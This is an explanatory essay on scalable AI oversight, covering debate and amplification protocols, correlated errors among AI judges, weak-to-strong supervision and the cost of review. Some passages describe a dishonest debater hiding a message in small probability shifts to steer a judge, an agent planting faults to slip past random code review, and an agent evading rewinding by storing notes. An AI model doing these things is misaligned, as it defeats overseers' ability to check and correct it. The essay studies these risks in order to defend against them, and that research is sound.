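This was a small test with some easily avoidable problems. Ought's own staff chose the claims and wrote the arguments for them, the task was ambiguous, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. The test is therefore weak evidence against amplification in general. It also provides little support for amplification, which relies on extra levels of argument being helpful. Arguments with subclaims did not do clearly better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim (69% of verdicts were correct compared with 65%, each under its own best rule).

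### Where the two proposals stand in 2026

Both proposals still influence plans for overseeing AI, although no leading lab has documented using either in production. ARC, the research organisation Christiano founded, now hopes to align powerful models differently, by detecting structure as training adds it to a model and using that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

The recursive idea still appears in plans to automate safety research. Bowkis and colleagues outline one such plan, drawing on proposals by Leike and others. Each generation of AI models works with human researchers to gather evidence that the next generation is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation is deployed and helps assess its successor, while people do a shrinking share of the work. Errors can build up here too. If each handover had an independent 95% chance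 of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be only about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues consider it unclear whether amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate would work for alignment research. Splitting up a safety assessment leaves questions such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Experts disagree about such questions, whereas the original proposals assumed that one person could answer each small question correctly. The answers also tend to depend on the same assumptions, which makes them hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

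Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods in which AI systems help people judge AI outputs. In its main example, two copies of a model each try to show a human judge the flaws in the other's output, which is closer to debate than to a tree of questions.

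## Debate: how a weak judge could settle a question beyond its reach

In debate, two AI models argue in front of a judge, who has to examine only the point on which they end up disagreeing, whereas in amplification somebody has to answer every small question in the tree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with the method while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

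Each model sees the question and gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The models choose their own answers, so both can defend the same one. After training, developers can ask a model for its answer and skip the debate.

For example, suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about expedited passports. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

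All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and they think only experiments can show whether it is true for a particular kind of task.

### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

Suppose the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to. Alice says 5,120 and Bob says 5,127. The judge has the list but only enough time to look up one number and do a few additions.

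Each debater has to state the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks that each debater's two sums add up to that debater's total. Since the totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half, and the debate moves to that half.

| Step | Numbers in dispute | Sum of the first half | Sum of the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st to 1,024th | Both say 2,540 | Alice 2,580, Bob 2,587 |
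| 2 | 513th to 1,024th | Alice 1,290, Bob 1,297 | Both say 1,290 |
| 10 | 641st and 642nd | Both say 6 | Alice 3, Bob 10 |

After ten steps only one number is left. The judge looks up the 642nd number, finds a 3 and rules for Alice. That took 20 small additions and one look at the list. A list of a million numbers would need only 20 steps.

A debater who gives the true sums throughout always wins, because the opponent is wrong wherever the two disagree, including on the last number. But the judge never examines the halves on which the debaters agree, so the verdict is reliable only if one of them tells the truth. If Alice and Bob had both given the same wrong sum for the first 512 numbers, Alice would still have won, with a wrong total.

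### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes are below some 100-digit number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Bob says which half she got wrong, and they continue with that half. After about 330 halvings, the judge tests whether a single number is prime, which a computer can do quickly. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10^50 steps.

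Their main theorem covers a much larger class of questions. It assumes a polynomial-time judge, one whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are fairly easy to compute. If one model supplies answers, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Each further turn of argument and reply allows harder questions. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

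The proof relies on turning any question in PSPACE into a game between Alice and Bob. The question becomes whether Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good second move, and so on until a simple test decides the winner. Alice can always win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no. When both play perfectly, the judge learns the answer by seeing who wins, as a beginner can count the score at the end of a professional game of Go.

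Perfect play requires the debaters to find the best move every time. In the prime-counting debate, Alice has to know the exact count before she speaks. Irving and colleagues therefore allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, and they describe the theorem as an analogy because no real model could play this well. Real debaters may also be unequal, and if Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Training a single model to play both sides keeps the two equal.

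The theorem also replaces the human judge with a program that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues imagine a person judging a dispute over a proof that is thousands of pages long and in a field they have never studied. One debater says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debaters narrow the dispute to whether one short statement follows from three others that they both accept. Someone who doesn't know the technical terms might still see that it follows. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this and left open whether people can make such judgements reliably.

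### Arguments too large for either debater to check

In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the models. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

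Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters break each argument into two to four short claims and follow up one objection at a time. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous words and chose a meaning later, once they knew which one would help them.

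The researchers addressed this problem with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no information about how the argument later developed. Copies that give different answers expose the ambiguity. With people, the researchers had to approximate this, for instance by having teammates answer for each other. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class of questions.

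The next, harder problem was that a dishonest debater could offer a very long argument with a small flaw somewhere in it. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not find the flaw, and under the rules an argument with no identified flaw counted as correct. Researchers now call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, think models trained to debate may well come to use such arguments, since people came up with them unprompted.

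They illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Take a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that one statement is false, but the test does not reveal the factors. If he could always identify the range containing the factor, he could divide it into 1,000 smaller ones and repeat the process until he found the factor. No published method can find the factor in a reasonable time for numbers of this size.

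If Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right range, and then he has to guess again within it. The judge will almost certainly check a number that is not a factor, and Alice will win, even if she doesn't know where the factor is either.

If the judge accepted Bob's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge would have to reject every long argument, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In this example, Bob can instead present the quick test himself and prove that it works, but a physicist whose confidence comes from years of solving similar problems may have no short argument to offer.

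Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the helpers cannot answer reliably, and the combined answer does not show which part went wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to ban arguments that nobody can check in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have Alice write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and points to a step that a person would reject. The judge then asks a person about that step alone.

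Theorists represent the person as an oracle, a source that answers any question without revealing how. Both debaters have to predict the oracle's answers well, because Bob checks each step by predicting what a person would say about it. The real person is there to ensure that neither debater can lie about those answers.

The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human answers stays fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins with only this much work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They have in mind tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

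People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol treats each human answer as partly random. The debaters state how likely a "yes" is at each step, and the judge settles a dispute by asking the question many times. The number of answers needed is still fixed, but with the constants given in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, it would be at least 19 million for one disputed step, even in the most favourable case. A tighter proof could probably reduce that figure a great deal.

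These rules defeat Alice's argument about the prime number, because she would have to write a line for every possible factor, and no computer could finish the list. They also exclude any correct argument that is too long to write out. Earlier forms of debate were attractive because they seemed able to handle such arguments by exploring only one branch.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

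Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in June 2025 that keeps the branching but no longer requires the honest opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely it is to be true. The debate then goes through the following moves:

1. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. She also says whether Bob's estimate for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
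2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim.
3. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses the same amount.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues with that one. In the last round, a human answer takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

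Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 40-step argument in which one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each step is 97.5% likely to be true. His figures give the conclusion no chance of being true, which matches his first estimate. Alice now has to find a step where 97.5% is wrong. If she picks one and says the estimate is too low, she gains 2.5 points when the step is true and loses 97.5 points when it is false. On average she gains nothing, because 97.5% is also her own best estimate.

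Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is sound and complete. Soundness means that for any Alice, however dishonest, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and who keeps her average reward low unless she usually answers correctly. Completeness means that an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims can earn a guaranteed minimum reward against any Bob. If Bob gives false estimates, he must eventually switch to true ones or face a human answer, and Alice gains from the inconsistency. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so this gain outweighs her earlier losses.

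The completeness result holds only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. The majority disappears only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten are wrong is at most 4%, even if errors tend to occur together. The stability parameter, ρ, is therefore 4. In a 40-step proof, one wrong step is enough to ruin the conclusion. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 40% chance of failing, so ρ is 40.

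Suppose that all 40 steps of Alice's proof are true and she knows it. Bob can still claim that exactly one step is false and give each step a 97.5% chance of being true. Whichever step Alice picks, she gains only 2.5 points, which may not make up for the reward she missed when Bob rejected her answer at the start. Her sound proof then does almost as badly as a flawed one, and the protocol rejects it. This can happen even when both debaters know that the answer is right.

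Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since soundness doesn't depend on stability. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. Mathematical proofs need every step to be right, but a proof assistant such as Lean could check the proofs while debate handled the rest. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter in practice are stable. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but she may not be able to find one.

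The numbers also limit what training could achieve. If an error of one percentage point in the last round is worth one point, the guaranteed average reward for honesty is 100/ρ^(d+1) points, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With ρ = 4 and three splits, that is about 0.4 points, so it may take hundreds of debates for honesty to show an advantage. Bob also needs eight times as much computation for each extra subclaim he has to consider at once. Ten subclaims multiply the computation by about a billion, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few pieces at a time.

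The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the true answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't show that training would find him. The results concern average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The main theorem in the earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.

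### How little a judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They measured this in bits, each equal to one yes-or-no answer.

Suppose the question can be settled by a computation of a million simple operations, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob then either accepts them all or gives the position of one that he says is wrong. Specifying one position in a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, the result of the disputed operation and its two input bits, then decides the debate by checking that operation.

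The number of bits the judge must read grows very slowly with the size of the computation. For a trillion operations, the judge would need to read about 43 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every part of the question.

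This result is encouraging about the judge's time, but it counts bits rather than human judgements. Most of the bits only tell the judge where to look, and the final check is simple logic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could easily find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. They leave open how many answers about human values a debate would need.

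### Questioning one model again and again

All these protocols need an honest debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that the two models may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. They look for ways to check a single untrusted model.

Computer scientists have long known how a weak checker can test a single powerful program's output, but their best-known results require a precise mathematical definition of the computation and do not hold when it includes calls to an oracle, such as questions to a person. No method can work for every such computation. For example, if the final answer depends on a million human judgements all being right, the checker has to verify all million.

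Chen and colleagues therefore restrict one group of their protocols to robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. The majority verdict of the 60 drug studies is robust, but the sum of 1,024 numbers is not, since one wrong number changes it. If more than 10% of the answers must be false for the output to be wrong, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false answer when the output is wrong. Like the stability condition, this restriction excludes delicate arguments.

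The checker also has to prevent the model from adapting its story to the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simple method. Once the model has worked out all its answers, the checker saves its state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The model doesn't remember the earlier questions, so it can do no better than if it had written down all its answers in advance. The 2019 debates used copies of a debater for a similar purpose.

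Guan and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was an image classifier that guessed a digit from six pixels. The claim to check was which way the majority of up to 67 million such guesses went. The checker called the oracle about 76 times and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false claim. At the largest size, checking took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, not counting a one-time preparation step. Proving the claim took about 60 times as long as the computation.

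A large majority among millions of random samples is an ideal case for this method. A legal opinion or a research plan usually has a few steps on which everything else depends, and nobody has shown how to make such work robust. Rewinding also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not reset, as an AI agent with access to files or the internet might.

### Winning honestly and steering the judge

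In September 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gave an example of how true evidence can steer a judge. A debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which it is. The debater proves this with accurate evidence, but chooses evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to consider. The judge reaches the correct verdict and also forms a view about who is to blame.

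The paper analyses a narrower version of this in the doubly-efficient protocol with random human answers. At each step, Alice shifts her stated probability slightly up or down to encode a hidden message. If each shift is small enough, Bob cannot successfully challenge it and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes, but the information adds up over the rounds. With the paper's constants, Alice could safely shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points, and she would need millions of rounds to convey most of a one-bit message. A short debate would reveal almost nothing this way. The choice of evidence about the bridge could have a much larger effect, but the theorems don't measure that.

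As a partial remedy, the paper lets Bob challenge a consistent drift over many rounds as well as a single bad estimate. Checking 10,000 rounds together would expose shifts about a sixth the size of the largest safe one. An honest Alice defending a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while one who shifted her estimates by a detectable amount would win less than 1% of the time. The check gives the judge more work and doesn't stop Alice from choosing her evidence selectively.

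### Whose answers count as correct

The judge settled the dispute over 1,024 numbers by looking at the list. Most debates that people would want to hold end instead with a person's answer to a small question, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear or an experiment supports a conclusion. In the theorems about doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and rewinding, those answers are true by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that human judgement defines correctness in the contract example.

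These theorems therefore guarantee agreement with people. If a protocol works as intended, its verdict matches the one people would reach by patiently answering every small question in the full argument. The theorems don't address whether people would answer those questions correctly.

In a hypothetical 1880 debate about whether the aether exists, Bob argues that light is a wave and that every wave needs something to travel through. Alice, who knows that light needs no medium, disputes the second claim. The judge asks physicists about it, and they agree with Bob because sound travels through air and ripples travel through water, so Bob wins. Both debaters followed the rules, and the protocol did what its theorem guarantees, because the physicists' answer was the standard of correctness. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to argue for the aether.

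Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full process, with people answering everything, would give safe results, even allowing for small deviations. The second is whether training by debate produces a model that behaves like that process. The theorems address only the second question. A systematic human bias can make the full process unsafe, and then even a perfect protocol only reproduces the bias with less human effort.

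Robustness helps when the wrong answers are few, and Irving has looked for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error. But when people share a mistaken belief, they may give wrong answers to every question it affects. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. They thought that once a judge's skill passed some threshold, only the debaters' abilities would limit what debate could achieve. Nobody knows whether people are above that threshold, or above Christiano's threshold for deliberation.

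Irving is particularly concerned about plans to use these methods to oversee AI systems that do safety research. People want to believe that a new safety scheme will work, so they are likely to err in the same direction. A debate about such a scheme could come down to a small question on which nearly every judge is too optimistic.

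## The case that a judge need only be right often enough

People rely on doctors, mechanics and accountants whose work they cannot check. They look for someone who is usually right and accept occasional mistakes. On a less strict view of oversight, people can treat judges of AI outputs the same way. They still need some reason to think a judge is reliable, even though they cannot assess the judge's verdicts themselves.

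### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose one surgeon tells a patient with a bad knee to have an operation and another tells her not to. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that could help her choose.

She could listen to the surgeons argue. She can't assess most of their premises, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first surgeon knows more. Quick, fluent answers are much weaker evidence, because a practised speaker can give them without knowing more.

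She could also ask how many other surgeons agree with each of them, or compare their qualifications, which show that other experts once approved of their training. Both kinds of evidence rely on experts whom she can't assess either.

Another clue is whether either expert stands to gain from their conclusion. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This test fails if a whole profession has the same bias. If surgeons in general are too keen on surgery, checking which of the two experts has a financial interest won't reveal that bias.

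Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. A novice can often check afterwards what only an expert could have predicted. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Likewise, the patient can't predict which treatment will work, but she can find out whether each surgeon's earlier patients can walk. She can then place some trust in people a successful surgeon has trained or recommends.

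Checking a track record works for AI systems whose results soon become obvious, such as weather forecasts. It works less well for a safety assessment whose mistakes might not show for years. Even when a record exists, the novice may have no access to it, as Goldman notes about jurors. The other tests may require some expertise too. A patient may need to know something about knees to tell whether a surgeon has answered an objection or changed the subject. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

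### What agreement is worth

Suppose the patient starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the operation is right for her, and that each surgeon gives the right advice 80% of the time. One recommendation to operate raises the probability to 80%. If a second surgeon independently says the same, it rises to about 94%. If the second surgeon repeats whatever the first one says, it stays at 80%. Goldman compares such experts to the followers of a guru, and an outsider learns nothing from how many followers there are. He also shows that a second expert who only sometimes follows the first adds nothing if the second is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

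Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that the chance that a majority of judges is right approaches certainty as the number of judges grows, provided that they vote independently on a question with two possible answers and each is more likely than not to be right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on four fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Each judge's average accuracy is still 60%, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, but adding more judges can't raise the accuracy of the majority vote above 80%.

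| Number of judges | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, all judges wrong on one fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 76% |
| 21 | 83% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

With nine judges, the panel with the shared blind spot does slightly better, because its members are more accurate on the other questions. A trial with a small panel would therefore not reveal that adding judges will soon stop helping.

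The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes an automatic grader that accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a reference. The grader rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Because all its errors were in the same direction, they reversed the result of a comparison between methods of estimating how confident a model should be.

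### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how close AI judges come to making independent errors. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual abilities but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

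A standard formula converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

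When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Agreement was still informative, because when the models disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes on this and two similar tasks.

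A panel can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any of them alone.

One might expect models from different companies to make different mistakes, but the two models in Kohli's panel with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families may help little even when it makes errors less correlated. They study how often two judges both accept the same false claim. If each judge accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, that happens at a rate of

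p² + r × p × (1 − p).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Choosing judges with a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing judges who each accept 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%. An overseer may therefore gain more from better judges than from more varied ones.

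Gorbett and colleagues measured this in 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly. They also tested the models' own yes-or-no answers. Of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted, between 8% and 37% were false on three of the four datasets, and fewer than 3% were false on the fourth, which consists of simple factual statements. The models answered without reasoning first, so these rates may not apply to models that reason before answering.

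Similar errors also distort the marks that models give each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It underrates models more accurate than itself, which is a serious problem if it is meant to supervise a stronger system. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

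Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a cheaper type of model had judged wrongly with high confidence. The language models made the same mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected total of about 121.

### Disagreement as a warning

Models do not share all their errors, so a second model can still expose some of the first one's. Llama-3-8B, for example, wrongly answered 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, assigned that answer a low probability. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this kind of warning on multiple-choice exam questions. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the second model assigned the wrong answer a lower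 probability 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty identified the wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, but the second did not have to be larger than the first.

Measuring the models' surprise does not reveal a falsehood that both accept. An overseer can catch some of these shared errors by asking both models about opposite statements. If both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share at least one error, and the overseer can know this without doing any arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues used this check on the three harder datasets to prove that at least 2% to 11% of what a typical pair accepted was false. But if both models accept the first statement and reject the second, their answers are wrong but consistent, and the overseer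 cannot use this check to distinguish them from correct answers.

### Learning what a weak supervisor meant

A model trained on flawed verdicts may also become more accurate than the judge who gave them. Suppose a supervisor sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but takes sarcasm literally. A strong model that can already recognise sarcasm might learn to sort reviews by the writer's actual opinion, and so get the sarcastic ones right. Or it might learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes.

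Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named their paper after the first outcome. Their hope was that a strong model already knows how to do the task, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do. To test this at OpenAI, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and trained a strong model on its answers. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

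(strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its answers scores 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers scores 90%, training on the weak model's answers has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

The strong models almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest ones often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor, the strongest student typically recovered about 25%, but nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for trusting its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to real oversight, students usually recovered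 only about 10%.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as the student matched the supervisor's answers more closely. With unlimited data, a student that matched those answers perfectly would make all the same mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) found the same late decline in simulations, and that students with poor earlier training never outperformed their supervisors.

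The errors a student copies depend on the student as well as the supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for a simple class of learners that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

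Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share. For example, if three thermometers read 20, 21 and 22 degrees, the room might be at 21, or it might be at 25 with all three reading too low. Someone who has only the readings can't tell which. A few correct answers can help decide how much to rely on each supervisor, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is.

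### Weak supervision in 2026

Newer methods recover much more of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a filter that uses a weak model's internal activity to predict which of its answers are right. They then trained stronger models only on the answers the filter rated most likely to be right. The table shows average scores on five sets of science and common-sense questions.

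| Student | Before training | Random weak answers | Filtered weak answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

The filter made a large difference for the first student and a small one for the second. About 98% of the answers that passed the filter in the second student's case were right, so that student had few errors to copy. The filter was trained on other questions with known answers, and it worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from exam questions to chess. The method therefore needs a similar task that somebody can already mark correctly.

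A strong model can also learn a skill from a weaker expert and surpass it. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on mathematics with a small expert model raised a stronger student model's score on difficult science questions from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the expert's 51.8%. A simpler version of the training reached 54.4% but made the student slightly worse at following instructions.

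The largest reported improvement came from AI agents working as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of predicting chat preferences. Two people had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. An overseer could not provide such scores if nobody knew the correct answers. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

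Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real oversight may be harder than in these experiments. A future model may be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human errors easier for it to copy than a small model's errors. Today's models were also trained on many human answers as good as those researchers try to elicit from them, but no one has written superhuman answers to train a future model on.

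### Oversight as a question of cost

When AI systems are not far ahead of people, overseers more often lack time than knowledge. Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug in a company's software. An engineer who spent a day on the new code, its tests and the agent's record of its work could probably tell whether the fix was sound or created a security hole, even without knowing the best possible fix. But if the company's agents submit 1,000 changes a day, its engineers can't spend a day on each.

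Oversight then becomes a matter of degree, and the aim is to get as much reliability as possible from the available time. Say 20 of the 1,000 changes are faulty and the engineers can fully review 100. If they choose at random, they will find two faults on average. If a warning signal that takes little effort to produce places half of the faulty changes among the 100 most suspicious, they will find ten by reviewing those.

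Gorbett and colleagues tested a signal of this kind on claims that two models had both accepted. On simple factual statements, reviewing the 10% of claims that the signal ranked as most suspicious would have uncovered 78% of the shared errors. The signal was much weaker on types of data it had not been trained on, so the engineers would need to keep testing it as the agents' work changed.

Random reviews find fewer ordinary faults for the same effort, but an agent can't learn to avoid them. If each change has a one in ten chance of a full review that would expose any fault, an agent that plants one fault a day has a 48% chance of going undetected for a week and a 4% chance for 30 days. That may be good enough if the company can undo the damage, but not if a single fault could expose every customer's medical records, because the first fault has a 90% chance of getting through. A review that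 finishes after the change has gone live may also come too late, and making agents wait for reviews makes them less useful.

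## How a verdict can be wrong when nothing guarantees the error will be found

An engineer who approves a faulty change to a company's software has made a mistake even if nobody looks at the change again. Few people would dispute that, because a crash or a theft could reveal the fault at any time. A verdict that a contract is valid or that a research plan is wise may never be tested in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether such a verdict could be wrong if no inquiry, however long, would expose the error.

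### A trial, a cake and an evening of bets

In a criminal trial, the right result is to convict the defendant if he committed the offence and acquit him if he did not. Courts have rules of evidence to help them reach it. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls this imperfect procedural justice, because the standard of correctness doesn't depend on the procedure and no workable procedure is sure to meet it. Even when everyone involved behaves properly, an honest witness can confuse two men who look alike, and a careful jury can convict the innocent one.

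Some procedures are sure to produce the right result. When several people want equal shares of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. If he can cut accurately and wants as much cake as he can get, he will cut it evenly, because otherwise the others will leave him the smallest piece. The standard of equal shares is set before the cutting, and the procedure is sure to meet it under these conditions. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice and thinks it is rare in cases of practical interest.

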